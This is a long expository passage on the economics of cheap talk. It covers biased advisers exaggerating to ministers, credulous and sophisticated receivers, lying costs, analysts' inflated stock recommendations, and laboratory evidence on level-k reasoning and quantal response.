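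Suppose the minister must set budgets for barriers on the north and south banks of a river. The needs are independent, and the adviser wants 30 million more than the minister for each. If there were only one barrier, this adviser would babble. But both players agree on how to split any given total, so the adviser can truthfully report the exact difference between the two needs. By symmetry, learning the difference doesn't change the minister's estimate of the total need. It therefore doesn't affect how much the minister spends overall, and the adviser has no reason to lie about it. Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh developed this idea of comparative statements in papers from 2007 and 2010.

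Marco Battaglini showed in 2002 that two advisers with different biases can often reveal everything. The minister relies on each adviser for the combination of needs on which that adviser's interests match the minister's, and the two answers together determine both needs.

Gilat Levy and Ronny Razin pointed out in 2007 that if large differences between the banks tend to occur when the total need is high, a report of a large difference also makes the minister spend more overall. The adviser then wants to exaggerate the difference. When the conflict over total spending is severe, this can prevent a single adviser from communicating anything.

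### Advisers who want the same thing in every state

Sobel argues that an adviser with a fixed ranking of the minister's actions cannot be informative. This argument assumes that the minister has a single best reply to each message. If the minister has only a few options, a message can leave them indifferent between two, and they may choose at random. The adviser can then be indifferent between messages.

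Arieli and colleagues give an example adapted from work by Elliot Lipnowski and Doron Ravid, which can be described in terms of the flood barrier. A wall and a gate are equally likely to be the right design. The minister builds a design only if at least 60 percent sure that it is right. The adviser gets 4 from a gate, 3 from a wall and 1 if nothing is built, whichever design is right. In equilibrium, the adviser always says "gate" when a gate is right, and says it two-thirds of the time when a wall is right. After hearing "gate", the minister is exactly 60 percent sure that a gate is right, and builds it with probability 2/3. The adviser therefore expects 3 from either message.

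This adviser is indifferent in every state. In the standard example, only an adviser exactly at a threshold is indifferent, and a slight change in the game moves the threshold only slightly. Blume and colleagues prove this for noise. Under condition (M), for any interval equilibrium of the game without noise, the noisy game has an equilibrium with almost the same thresholds if errors are rare enough. When the adviser is indifferent whatever the truth is, a slight change could eliminate the equilibrium.

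Arieli and colleagues find that the wall-and-gate equilibrium survives if the minister has a tiny amount of private evidence. An adviser who knows that a gate is right strictly prefers to say "gate", because the minister's evidence will tend to support it. Only an adviser who knows that a wall is right must stay indifferent, and a small adjustment ensures this.

Suppose the minister can also choose a wall built by a rival department, which gives the adviser 0 and which the minister prefers if at least 80 percent sure that a wall is right. To keep the minister below that level of certainty, the adviser must sometimes say "wall" when a gate is right, and must therefore be indifferent about what to say in both states. The minister's evidence, however weak, makes the odds of each reply differ between the states, so the adviser can no longer be indifferent in both and still get 3. Another equilibrium,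 worth 2 to the adviser, survives if the evidence is a yes-or-no signal that is equally reliable in both states. Arieli and colleagues prove that, with two states, the adviser's best equilibrium survives exactly when it either conveys nothing or sometimes reveals one of the states with certainty.

Uncertainty about the adviser's preferences does more damage. According to *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (Steg, Garashli and colleagues, 2024), Christoph Diehl and Christoph Kuzmics examined this in 2021 using Chakraborty and Harbaugh's model, in which the adviser's ranking does not depend on the state. If the minister is even slightly unsure what that ranking is, no informative equilibrium survives. Almost every possible adviser then strictly prefers one message whatever the state, so the message depends on the adviser's tastes and contains no information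 about the barrier. Uncertainty about the bias did not have this effect in the money-seeker example, because the other kind of adviser wanted different budgets at different needs.

Steg and colleagues consider a milder change, in which the adviser's preferences depend slightly on the state and the minister knows them exactly. If an equilibrium had to survive every small change of this kind, only payoffs that need no communication would remain. They therefore require only that it survive a range of such changes, which can be arbitrarily small, and not just isolated ones. With two states, some equilibria fail even this test. At least one equilibrium that gives the adviser the highest equilibrium payoff always passes. In one of their examples, every payoff from 0 to 1 is possible in equilibrium, but only 0 and 1 are possible in equilibria that pass.

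### Where the intervals survive

Some changes remove the intervals by giving the adviser their ideal budget, or the best budget still on offer, over some range of needs. An adviser who may be unbiased, or whose messages often go astray, can reveal low needs exactly. Ivanov's falling tests reveal high needs, and a second barrier lets the adviser reveal the difference between two needs. Giving the minister a private source can also remove the intervals, but by leaving only babbling, in which the adviser's messages carry no information.

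Other changes keep the intervals but move the thresholds. Limiting what the adviser knows allows more intervals, of more equal length, and making information harder to obtain can reverse the order of their lengths. Rare errors, a lottery mid-conversation and a mediator who sometimes recommends a low budget at random all shift the lowest thresholds until the adviser at zero gets what they want.

The thresholds do not change if a mediator only relays messages, or if the engineers withhold only details that the adviser would not have passed on. For example, an adviser with a bias of 5 million sends the same messages after reading the whole report as after learning only which of the three equilibrium intervals contains the need.

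## Credulous receivers and honest senders

So far, every minister has known how the adviser chooses words. Suppose instead that some ministers are credulous and spend whatever figure the adviser names. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, showed that even a tiny share of such ministers allows an equilibrium in which the other ministers can infer the exact need from the adviser's figure, provided that the need has no upper limit. The credulous ministers overspend, and they overspend by more when there are fewer of them.

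### An adviser who may be believed

Let α be the probability that the minister is credulous. The adviser knows α but can't tell which kind of minister is listening. For now, suppose the need can be any number, with no lower or upper limit.

Exaggeration has no natural limit when all ministers are sophisticated. A credulous minister gives the adviser a reason to limit it, because a claim that is far too high does damage if the minister acts on it.

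Suppose the adviser always claims t + c when the need is t. A sophisticated minister subtracts c and spends t, which is b less than the adviser wants. A credulous minister spends t + c. If the adviser raises the claim by a further x, both kinds of minister spend x more, and the adviser's expected loss is

(1 − α)(x − b)² + α(c + x − b)².

In equilibrium, the adviser must not want to change the claim, so the derivative of this loss with respect to x must be zero at x = 0:

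−2(1 − α)b + 2α(c − b) = 0, which gives c = b/α.

The second derivative is 2 for all α and c, so x = 0 is the adviser's best choice among all possible changes, not just small ones. The calculation doesn't use the prior, so the result holds for any distribution of needs.

With a bias of 0.05 and one credulous minister in ten, the adviser exaggerates by 0.5, or 50 million. An adviser who sees a need of 40 million therefore claims 90 million. Nine ministers in ten spend 40 million, which is 5 million less than the adviser wants, and the tenth spends 90 million, which is 45 million more than the adviser wants. Claiming slightly more would move the nine ministers' spending closer to what the adviser wants and the tenth's further away, and the two effects cancel because 0.9 × 5 equals 0.1 × 45.

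Because a larger claim now affects the adviser directly, through the credulous ministers, the game becomes one of costly signalling.

### Who pays for the exaggeration

Sophisticated ministers correct for the exaggeration and lose nothing, while credulous ministers each lose (b/α)². Since a share α of ministers are credulous, the average loss over all ministers is b²/α. The table gives the losses for a bias of 5 million.

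| Share of credulous receivers | Exaggeration | Credulous receiver's loss | Average receiver's loss | Sender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 million | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0 |
| 50% | 10 million | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.0025 |
| 25% | 20 million | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.0075 |
| 10% | 50 million | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.0225 |
| 1% | 500 million | 25 | 0.25 | 0.2475 |

As credulous ministers become rarer, the average loss rises because each credulous minister's loss grows faster than their number shrinks. The adviser's loss, b²(1/α − 1), also rises, since the adviser shares the harm from budgets that are far too large. When α is zero, nothing limits the claims, and Kartik and colleagues note that only interval equilibria remain, even on an unlimited scale.

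The adviser does much better when speaking to many people at once and caring only about their average response. Suppose that a hundred town councils read the same forecast and ten of them are credulous. The adviser again adds 50 million. Ninety councils spend the right amount and ten spend 50 million too much, so average spending is 5 million above the need, which is what the adviser wants. Kartik and colleagues show that the adviser can get the desired average whatever the share of credulous listeners. They have in mind a financial analyst who addresses a whole market.

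With a single minister, the constant rule fails if the need has a lower limit. If needs start at zero, the rule requires an adviser who sees a need of zero to claim 50 million, but this adviser would rather say "five" and get 5 million from a credulous minister, even if a sophisticated one then spent nothing. Kartik and colleagues therefore concentrate on an equilibrium in which the adviser who sees the lowest need says "five" and the exaggeration grows with the need. With α at 0.1, their equation gives an exaggeration of 28.7 million at a need of 10 million and 43.7 million at 50 million, approaching 50 million as the need rises.

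### When the adviser runs out of numbers

On the original scale from 0 to 100 million, an adviser who must add 50 million to every need has no figure left for needs above 50 million. In *Naive audience and communication bias*, Ottaviani and Squintani (2006) study this case, assuming that credulous ministers know the scale and so spend 100 million when the adviser claims 130 million. If they spent 130 million, full revelation would still be possible. Under this assumption, the adviser reports low needs exactly, in inflated figures, but for high needs reports only the interval that contains them.

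Suppose the bias is 5 million and half the ministers are credulous. The adviser then reports 10 million more than the need if the need is below 88 million, and claims 100 million if it is larger. When the need is exactly 88 million, the adviser wants the minister to spend 93 million. If the adviser reports 98 million, credulous ministers spend 98 million and sophisticated ones spend 88 million, so both miss the adviser's ideal by 5 million. If the adviser reports 100 million, credulous ministers spend 100 million, which is 7 million too much, and sophisticated ones spend 94 million, which is 1 million too much. The average squared error is 25 in both cases, with amounts in millions, so the adviser is indifferent between the two reports.

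When fewer ministers are credulous, the top of the scale splits into more intervals, each 4b longer than the one below it. The number of intervals depends only on α, with one if α is above 1/4, two if it is between 1/12 and 1/4, and three if it is between 1/24 and 1/12. In the standard example, the same cut-offs applied to the bias determine the number of intervals. With α at 0.1, exact reports stop at 48.4 million, and the two intervals above run from 48.4 to 64.2 million and from 64.2 to 100 million. The adviser reports a different figure for each interval, both close to 100 million.

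If the scale were ten times as long and the bias still 5 million, the adviser would report about 95 percent of needs exactly. The unlimited scale is therefore a reasonable approximation when the bias is small compared with the range of possible needs.

### Warning the credulous

Teaching people to distrust biased advice reduces what the adviser reveals. Suppose that half the ministers are credulous and a campaign cuts the share to one in ten. According to Ottaviani and Squintani's formulas, exact reports then stop at 48.4 million instead of 88 million, and the expected losses change as follows.

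| Receiver | Loss before the campaign | Loss after it |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated throughout | 0.0001 | 0.0042 |
| Converted by the campaign | 0.0094 | 0.0042 |
| Still credulous | 0.0094 | 0.1668 |
| Average | 0.0048 | 0.0204 |

Only the converted ministers gain. The remaining credulous ministers lose twice as much as they would by ignoring the adviser, because claims are inflated by 50 million. Sophisticated ministers still do better than in the three-interval equilibrium, where their loss is 0.0159, because the adviser's fear that a minister will take an exaggerated claim literally keeps the claims informative. Ottaviani and Squintani conclude that reducing the adviser's bias is safer than educating the audience.

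They also find that if every minister is credulous, the adviser in effect sets the budget, up to the limit of 100 million. With a bias of 5 million, the minister's loss is then 0.0024, far less than when every minister is sophisticated. In *Strategic communication of narratives* (2024), a sender chooses how to interpret past data for the receiver, and the receiver also sometimes prefers to be naive.

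These comparisons assume that the players move from one exact-reporting equilibrium to another, but they need not. Ottaviani and Squintani prove that every interval outcome of the original game remains an equilibrium outcome if the share of credulous ministers is small enough. In the three-interval equilibrium, the adviser names one of the three budgets, "6.7", "30" or "73.3", and both kinds of minister spend that amount, so neither is deceived.

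However, an adviser who sees a need of 40 million wants 45 million, and might say "forty-five" hoping the minister is credulous. To prevent this, sophisticated ministers must respond to the unexpected claim by spending less than 30 million. If one minister in ten is credulous, a response of 28.3 million keeps average spending at 30 million, so the claim adds risk without raising the average. But a minister has little reason to infer a lower need from a higher claim, and Ottaviani and Squintani themselves find such beliefs somewhat implausible.

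Ottaviani and Squintani's exact-reporting equilibrium also relies on an odd belief. They assume that a sophisticated minister who heard a claim below b/α, which the adviser never makes, would infer the highest possible need and spend 100 million. If such a claim led to a small budget instead, advisers who see small needs would start making low claims. With α at 0.1, a response of 100 million would tempt advisers who see the largest needs to make low claims, but a response of 90 million would deter everyone from making them.

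### When lying has a price

An adviser may also hesitate to exaggerate because lying itself lowers the adviser's payoff. An auditor may check the figures later, a false report takes work to make consistent, or the adviser may dislike lying. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, adds such a penalty to the Crawford-Sobel game. In his main example, an adviser who claims m when the need is t loses an extra k(m − t)², where k sets the size of the penalty.

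When claims have an upper limit, no lying cost is large enough to make every adviser reveal the need exactly. Each adviser must exaggerate to be told apart from advisers who see lower needs, but the adviser who sees the largest need has no larger figure to claim. Kartik therefore studies equilibria in which advisers who see low needs reveal them exactly through inflated claims, and advisers who see high needs all claim the maximum.

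Suppose the bias is 5 million, k is 1/4 and every minister is sophisticated. An adviser who sees a need of zero claims zero. The exaggeration rises to 14 million at a need of 10 million and 18.2 million at a need of 30 million, approaching b/k = 20 million. Every adviser who sees a need above 80.1 million claims 100 million. The minister's expected loss is 0.0007, compared with 0.0159 under cheap talk and 0.0025 when the minister lets the adviser set the budget.

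Exaggerating hurts the adviser and fools no one, but reporting honestly would be worse because ministers expect inflated figures. An adviser who saw a need of 30 million and reported it truthfully would get 14.5 million.

Lying costs help communication even when the two players' interests are far apart. With a bias of 30 million and no lying costs, the adviser's message conveys nothing. Kartik finds that only the uninformative outcome remains if the bias is at least k + 1/4, so here any k above 0.05 is enough for some communication. With k at 1/4, the adviser reports needs below 20 million exactly, and the minister's loss falls from 0.0833 to 0.0427.

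As the lying cost k falls, the range of exact reports shrinks and claims become more inflated. With a bias of 5 million and k below about 0.0022, there is an equilibrium in which every adviser claims 100 million, whatever the need. This claim can still convey information because Kartik lets the adviser phrase the same figure in many ways, and the adviser uses a different phrasing for each of the three intervals of the most informative equilibrium. This mechanism underlies the argument in an earlier section that small lying costs eliminate the less informative equilibria.

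As the cost of lying rises, claims move closer to the truth and fewer advisers claim the maximum. Kartik extends the model to let the adviser stay silent at no cost, assuming a bias so large that the adviser always wants the maximum budget. Sophisticated ministers take silence to mean the lowest need, so no adviser gains by it. When lying costs almost nothing, everyone claims the maximum and the minister learns nothing, as in cheap talk. When the cost is very high, nearly everyone tells the truth, as in verifiable disclosure.

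Kartik also shows that credulous ministers amount to a kind of lying cost, with k equal to α/(1 − α), but this cost is lowest when the adviser claims t + b, the amount the adviser would like a credulous minister to spend. This gives a more natural equilibrium for the flood barrier when α is 0.1. The adviser who sees a need of zero says "five", as on the scale without an upper limit, and the exaggeration grows as the need rises. Exact reports continue up to a need of 53.3 million, and one threshold remains above that, at about 66.6 million. Sophisticated ministers no longer need to spend heavily when they hear a small claim.

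### Advisers who always tell the truth

Chen (2011), in *Perturbed communication games with honest senders and naive receivers*, studies a game in which the adviser may be honest and always state the true need, and the minister may be credulous. An honest adviser might see any need, so the minister could hear any figure on the scale. Bayes' rule therefore determines what a sophisticated minister should believe after each figure, and the theorist does not have to choose beliefs for unexpected claims.

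Strategic advisers exaggerate and cluster on certain figures, and sophisticated ministers discount what they hear. Chen finds that a sophisticated minister may respond to a bolder claim with a smaller budget. If strategic advisers with a wide range of needs cluster on "one hundred" but seldom say "ninety-five", the lower figure is more likely to come from an honest adviser and so deserves more trust. Because a credulous minister still gives a larger budget for "one hundred", strategic advisers do not all switch to "ninety-five".

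As honest advisers and credulous ministers both become very rare, play approaches the most informative equilibrium of the Crawford-Sobel game, and strategic advisers report only the highest figures.

Honest advisers can also matter when no minister is credulous. Kartik and colleagues cite a model by Blanes in which the adviser may be honest, the minister is fully strategic, and the state follows a normal distribution. The minister becomes more suspicious as the claim rises, and claims reveal the exact state only below a certain level.

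As in the earlier example of an adviser who may want as much money as possible, low figures are reliable and high ones are vague. Ministers in that example spent the right amount on average, but credulous ministers overspend, so the model can explain successful deception as well as inflated language.

### What the argument requires

The derivation of b/α requires some words to have a fixed effect on some ministers, but it doesn't require a shared understanding of what the words mean. Kartik and colleagues allow for partly credulous ministers, who know that the adviser may mislead them and correct for it by a rule of thumb. If such a minister subtracts 20 million from every claim and the adviser knows this, the adviser adds 70 million instead of 50 million, and the minister still overspends by 50 million. But if no minister attaches a fixed meaning to any word, as with algorithms that start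 without a common code, nothing stops the exaggeration.

The adviser must also have a belief about α. Kartik and colleagues point out that the adviser need only believe, perhaps wrongly, that the minister might be credulous. If the adviser thinks that one minister in ten is credulous but none are, every minister learns the exact need and nobody overspends. Sophisticated ministers, however, must know what the adviser believes. Suppose the adviser believes that α is 0.1 and adds 50 million, but a sophisticated minister thinks the adviser believes α is 0.2 and subtracts only 25 million. The minister then overspends by 25 million and loses 0.0625, about four times the loss in the three-interval equilibrium.

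Such errors are most serious when credulous ministers are rare, because b/α then changes quickly with α. So the claim that a tiny share of credulous receivers makes full revelation possible is mathematically correct but fragile. With a larger share, the exaggeration is modest and small disagreements about α matter less. Ottaviani and Squintani argue that their model fits laboratory games, in which subjects inflate their messages and reveal more than the standard theory predicts. The next section considers another explanation, based on limited reasoning about other players.

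### Small investors and analysts' recommendations

Stock analysts resemble the biased adviser. Their brokerages earn more commission from "buy" than from "sell" recommendations, and companies may deny access to analysts who rate them poorly. Analysts whose bank also helps the company issue shares have a further reason to please it. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2004), in *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?*, tested whether investors allow for these incentives.

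They combined analysts' recommendations with New York Stock Exchange trades from 1993 to 2002, and used trade size to separate small, mostly individual investors from large, mostly institutional ones. They then measured whether each group bought or sold unusually heavily after a recommendation. Only 4.5 percent of recommendations were negative, and those from analysts affiliated with the company's bank were even more favorable.

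| Recommendation | Large traders | Small traders |
|---|---|---|
| Buy | No unusual trading | Unusual buying |
| Hold | Unusual selling | No unusual trading |

Large traders behaved as if every recommendation were about one grade too high, while small traders took the recommendations at face value. Large traders also discounted favorable recommendations more when they came from affiliated analysts, and bought unusually heavily only after a "strong buy" from an unaffiliated one. Small traders treated the two kinds of analyst alike. A portfolio that took the recommendations at face value, as small traders did, lost money, and lost more when it followed affiliated analysts.

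Malmendier and Shanthikumar argue that small investors' trades aren't explained by the difficulty of finding out which analysts are affiliated. Investors who knew about the bias in general but couldn't identify the affiliated analysts would discount every recommendation somewhat, and would sell after a "hold". They could also rely on brokerages that have no investment bank, which are easy to identify and whose recommendations are the least inflated, but small investors showed no unusual reaction to these recommendations. Inattention is also an unlikely explanation, because small investors clearly noticed the recommendations and acted on them.

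Analysts might also be sincere optimists who choose to cover the companies they like. In that case they would not be strategic senders, but investors should still discount their recommendations. In a second study, *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?*, Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007) used the earnings forecasts issued alongside recommendations to separate optimism from deliberate distortion. They found that small traders follow the recommendations but not the forecasts. The same investor may therefore be credulous about one kind of message and not another, whereas the models assign each receiver a fixed type.

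The trading data support the models' basic assumption that some receivers take messages literally while others correct for bias. They are not a test of the prediction that exaggeration equals b/α, which would require measuring both the analysts' bias and the share of credulous investors. Trade size is also only a rough indicator of who is trading.

Kartik and colleagues note that if all investors were sophisticated, a bank would want to separate its analysts from its dealmakers, since bias would only make its advice less informative. If some investors are credulous, the bank can profit from misleading them and may not choose to separate the two. A rule requiring separation would protect credulous investors without harming sophisticated ones, who can decode the recommendations either way. Competition between analysts does not seem to be a substitute for such a rule. Malmendier and Shanthikumar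 found that affiliated analysts inflated their recommendations more for companies covered by more analysts.

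## Levels of reasoning and what subjects do in experiments

In the last section, sophisticated ministers know how much the adviser exaggerates, and the adviser knows how common credulous ministers are. Level-k models drop these assumptions. Each player guesses that the other reasons one step less and makes the best reply to that guess, even if the guess is wrong.

### A ladder that starts from honesty

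Economists first used levels of reasoning to explain how people play guessing games. In 2003, Vincent Crawford applied the idea to communication in a study of players who announce what they intend to do (Lafky, Lai and Lim, 2022, *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*).

A model of levels of reasoning needs a lowest level, called level 0, that does not reason about the other player. In most games, economists assume that a level-0 player chooses at random. Cai and Wang (2003) explain in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* why this assumption does not work for cheap talk. A sender who picks words at random is babbling, so every higher level would stay at the babbling equilibrium. They therefore follow Crawford and start with a sender who tells the truth and a receiver who believes the message.

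The level-0 adviser reports the true need, and the level-0 minister spends whatever the adviser says. The level-1 adviser expects to be believed and, with a bias of 5 million, adds that amount to the report. The level-1 minister subtracts it. The level-2 adviser expects this and adds 10 million, and so on. The same escalation rules out honesty in equilibrium, but here each person stops after a few steps.

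If the minister and the adviser stop at the same level, the minister spends exactly what the barrier needs. If the adviser is one level ahead, the minister spends 5 million too much, which is what the adviser wanted. A gap of two levels makes the budget wrong by 10 million, for a loss of 0.01. The loss in the best equilibrium, which has three intervals, is 0.0159, so players two levels apart can still communicate better than in any equilibrium.

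The exception is the top of the scale, where the adviser has no larger figure to report. A level-1 adviser says "one hundred" for every need above 95 million, so the only threshold is at 95 million. For a level-2 adviser the threshold falls to about 91 million, and it keeps falling at higher levels. These steps are the same as the repeated best replies that lead players to the three-interval equilibrium in an earlier section. There, everyone adjusts together over time, whereas in a level-k population people at different steps play each other.

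### A game with five states

Dickhaut, McCabe and Mukherji (1995) ran the first direct test of Crawford and Sobel's theory, in *An experimental study of strategic information transmission*. States and actions were the numbers 1 to 4, and a message could name one state or several neighbouring ones. According to Blume, Lai and Lim's (2017) survey, *Strategic Information Transmission*, four senders and four receivers played twelve rounds in changing pairs. The best equilibrium did not explain the data, but messages became less informative as preferences diverged. Actions also matched the state less often, although this effect was weak between neighbouring treatments.

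Cai and Wang found two weaknesses in this design. First, a receiver who knows nothing is indifferent between actions 2 and 3. If such a receiver breaks the tie by copying the message, half the time the result looks like trust. Second, the same pairs met three times, so they could build a relationship.

In Cai and Wang's game, the state is 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 with equal probability. The sender sees it and sends one of these numbers, or asks the computer to pick one at random from several of them. The receiver then chooses an action from 1 to 9. Each player earns 110 − 10d^1.4 points, where d is the distance between the action and that player's ideal action. The receiver's ideal is the state, and the sender's is the state plus the bias, which was 0.5, 1.2, 2 or 4. The subjects, mostly undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, drew their roles again each round, and no two played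 each other more than once.

With a bias of 4, the only equilibrium outcome is babbling, in which the receiver always chooses 5. In Cai and Wang's level-k model for this case, a level-k sender best responds to a receiver one level lower, and a level-k receiver best responds to a sender of the same level.

| Player | Sender's message in states 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | Receiver's action after messages 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 |
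|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 |
| Level 1 | 5, 7, 9, 9, 9 | 1, 1, 1, 3, 7 |
| Level 2 | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| Best reply to the subjects' actual play | 7, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 2, 3, 3, 4, 6 |

The level-1 sender adds 4 to the state, reporting 1 as "5" and 3 as "7". It reports 5, 7 and 9 all as "9", the largest message. The level-1 receiver corrects for this. After "9" the state could be 5, 7 or 9, so the best action is 7. A level-1 sender never sends "1" or "3", and Cai and Wang assume that the receiver infers state 1 from either message.

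The level-2 sender knows that message "9" leads to action 7 and message "7" leads to action 3. In state 1 this sender wants action 5 and is indifferent between the two messages, and Cai and Wang break the tie in favour of "9". In every other state, "9" is strictly better. The level-2 sender therefore sends "9" in every state, so the level-2 receiver learns nothing from it and chooses 5, which is the babbling outcome.

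With a bias of 2, the same steps take longer, and the threshold moves down the scale. A level-1 sender uses one message for states 7 and 9 and a separate message for each lower state. A level-2 sender groups 5, 7 and 9 together. A level-3 sender in state 3 is indifferent between two messages, and if that sender chooses the higher one, only state 1 remains separate. This is the most informative equilibrium for a bias of 2, and further reasoning doesn't change it. Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2009) point out in *Pinocchio's Pupil* that level-k reasoning offers a way to choose among equilibria, since higher levels lead to the most informative one.

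### What the subjects revealed

Cai and Wang measured communication by three correlations. Each cell of the table gives the prediction of the most informative equilibrium, followed by the value they observed.

| Bias | States that share a message in equilibrium | State and message | Message and action | State and action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | 1.000 / 0.916 | 1.000 / 0.965 | 1.000 / 0.876 |
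| 1.2 | 1 and 3; 5, 7 and 9 | 0.750 / 0.896 | 0.866 / 0.924 | 0.866 / 0.830 |
| 2 | 3, 5, 7 and 9 | 0.500 / 0.734 | 0.707 / 0.794 | 0.707 / 0.618 |
| 4 | all | 0.000 / 0.391 | 0.000 / 0.542 | 0.000 / 0.207 |

All three observed correlations fall as the bias rises, as Crawford and Sobel's theory predicts. But at the three larger biases, senders' messages are closer to the truth than the theory predicts, and receivers follow them more closely than it predicts. Economists call this overcommunication.

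The evidence is strongest at a bias of 4. At the two middle biases, the predictions about messages depend on which words the players use. Cai and Wang assume that a sender grouping states 3, 5, 7 and 9 names one of the four at random. If the sender said "9" in all four states instead, the receiver would learn just as much, but the predicted correlation between state and message would rise from 0.5 to 0.707, close to the observed 0.734.

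The correlation between state and action doesn't depend on which words senders use, and at the middle biases it was slightly lower than predicted. The shortfall was statistically significant at a bias of 2 but not at 1.2. At these biases, senders revealed more and receivers trusted more than they would in equilibrium, but the actions matched the states less well because receivers often read a message differently from how the sender meant it. For example, a receiver who subtracts 2 from an honest message chooses an action 2 too low.

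Part of the shortfall may come from the design, since a receiver who saw "7" could not tell whether the sender had chosen 7 or had let the computer draw it from a longer list. In another session, Cai and Wang sent messages such as "7 or 9" exactly as the sender wrote them. The correlation between state and action exceeded the prediction, at 0.895 for a bias of 1.2 and 0.755 for a bias of 2. They had also reduced the payoff loss from large errors in that session, so the change in messages may not be the only cause. Blume, Lai and Lim report Daniel Wood's later finding that the option of sending imprecise messages improved communication in a similar game.

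Payoffs averaged over both roles were very close to the predictions except at the smallest bias. At a bias of 4, the average was 51.4 points, against a prediction of 50.5. But senders earned more than equilibrium predicts (36.9 points against 29.5), and receivers earned less (65.8 against 71.6). Receivers could have earned 71.6 points by ignoring every message and always choosing 5, so on average they did worse by responding to the messages.

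The messages did contain useful information. The next table shows what each one meant on average at a bias of 4 and how receivers responded.

| Message | Times sent | Average state | Average action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 2.87 | 2.77 |
| 3 | 53 | 3.76 | 4.09 |
| 5 | 80 | 3.25 | 4.29 |
| 7 | 84 | 4.07 | 4.79 |
| 9 | 332 | 5.96 | 6.61 |

The average state behind "5" is lower than the average state behind "3". The level-k model predicts this when some senders are honest and others are level-1, though it would be odd if every sender exaggerated a little. A level-1 sender never says "3", and says "5" only when the state is 1. Of the 80 messages of "5", 35 came from state 1 and 23 from state 5. Receivers chose actions about 1 too high after "5" and 0.65 too high after "9", so they discounted the exaggeration too little.

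To test whether receivers were deferring to an expert, Cai and Wang ran a session in which senders learned the true state only 90 percent of the time and otherwise saw a random number. The results hardly changed. The journal version, *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (2006), has the same main findings: communication falls as preferences diverge, average payoffs stay close to equilibrium, and subjects overcommunicate.

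### Sorting subjects by level

In one session, 32 subjects played 31 rounds with a bias of 4, so each had about 15 rounds in each role. Cai and Wang assigned a subject to a level if at least 60 percent of the subject's choices matched it, allowing actions to be off by one. They could assign a level to 24 of the 32 subjects in the sender role and to 26 in the receiver role. They also calculated what a subject at each level would have earned per round against the other subjects' actual choices.

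| Level | Senders | Points as sender | Receivers | Points as receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 22.8 | 3 | 58.2 |
| 1 | 8 | 46.1 | 3 | 71.9 |
| 2 | 10 | 48.7 | 11 | 71.6 |
| Best reply to actual play | 4 | 50.3 | 9 | 76.6 |
| Unclassified | 8 | – | 6 | – |

A sender could gain 23 points a round by moving from honesty (level 0) to level 1, but only 4 more by moving from there to the best possible strategy. Most senders had moved beyond level 0. Receivers also lost points through mistakes, earning 65.7 in this session when they would have earned 76.6 with the best reply.

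Some subjects were very consistent. One told the truth in 91 percent of rounds as a sender and took messages literally in 95 percent of rounds as a receiver.

The classification is less clear than it looks in the table. A level-2 sender and one who best responds to actual play differ only in state 1, and a level-2 receiver behaves the same as a receiver in equilibrium. Cai and Wang had to break several ties between levels, so they call the results inconclusive.

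Cai and Wang then asked whether this mixture of levels could reproduce the overall results, which requires an assumption about the unclassified subjects. The mixture predicts too much communication if those subjects act like level 0 half the time and like level 1 the other half, but it fits well if they act like level 0 half the time and at random the other half, as the next table shows. Because they tried both assumptions on data they already had, this fit is weaker support than correctly predicting new data would be.

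Cai and Wang also tried a model closer to those in the last section, in which rational players know how many others are honest, credulous or level 1, and take this into account in equilibrium. It predicts a correlation of 0.608 between state and action, more than three times the 0.183 observed in this session. They attribute the difference to the model's lack of random error.

### Players with correct beliefs who make mistakes

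The main rival to level-k reasoning leaves beliefs correct and drops exact maximisation. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced it in the 1990s as quantal response equilibrium. Players make mistakes, but they make costly mistakes less often. In state s, the sender chooses message m with probability

P(m | s) = exp(λU(m, s)) / Σ exp(λU(m′, s)),

where U is the sender's expected payoff from a message and the sum runs over all the messages. If λ is zero, the sender chooses at random, and as λ grows, the choice approaches the exact best reply. Receivers choose actions by the same formula. They know the sender's probabilities and apply Bayes' rule to them.

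Mistakes can make messages informative even when the bias is 4. Suppose receivers choose action 3 on average after hearing "1" and action 6 after hearing "9". In state 1 the sender wants 5, and loses 16 points by saying "1" instead of "9". In state 9 the sender wants 13, and loses 99 points by making the same mistake. Senders therefore say "1" by mistake much more often when the state is low. Receivers are then right to choose a lower action after "1" than after "9", so the pattern can sustain itself.

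The table compares the two accounts with the results of the session where the bias was 4. The column for levels uses the assumption that the unclassified subjects sometimes act at random.

| Measure | Actual | Babbling | Levels with random errors | Quantal response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State and message | 0.376 | 0 | 0.388 | 0.328 |
| Message and action | 0.534 | 0 | 0.517 | 0.403 |
| State and action | 0.183 | 0 | 0.222 | 0.180 |
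| Sender's payoff | 37.4 | 29.5 | 35.8 | 23.5 |
| Receiver's payoff | 65.7 | 71.6 | 67.9 | 66.3 |

Quantal response, with a single estimated parameter λ, predicts the relationship between state and action almost exactly, but it puts senders' payoffs well below even those from babbling. Cai and Wang suspect that their subjects avoided the worst mistakes more reliably than the formula implies. Because the model gives everyone the same λ, it also cannot account for one subject telling the truth every round while another always says "9".

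Quantal response also depends on literal meaning. To calculate the equilibrium, Cai and Wang started from a truthful sender and let sender and receiver adjust until nothing changed. When they started from a sender who chose messages at random, the calculation soon settled on babbling.

Toshiji Kawagoe and Hirokazu Takizawa compared the accounts in three smaller games, with two states and the messages "I am type A" and "I am type B". Blume, Lai and Lim report that many subjects in these games told the truth as senders and believed the messages they got as receivers, and that level-k reasoning explained this better than quantal response or several refinements of equilibrium, including Farrell's test of new claims.

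### Where senders look

Two theories may predict the same message but require the sender to use different information. Wang and colleagues therefore tracked where senders looked on the screen, recording eye position every 4 milliseconds. The state, the message and the action were each a number from 1 to 5, and the bias was 0, 1 or 2. In the main version, subjects played 45 rounds with changing partners, and the eye-movement analysis uses ten senders.

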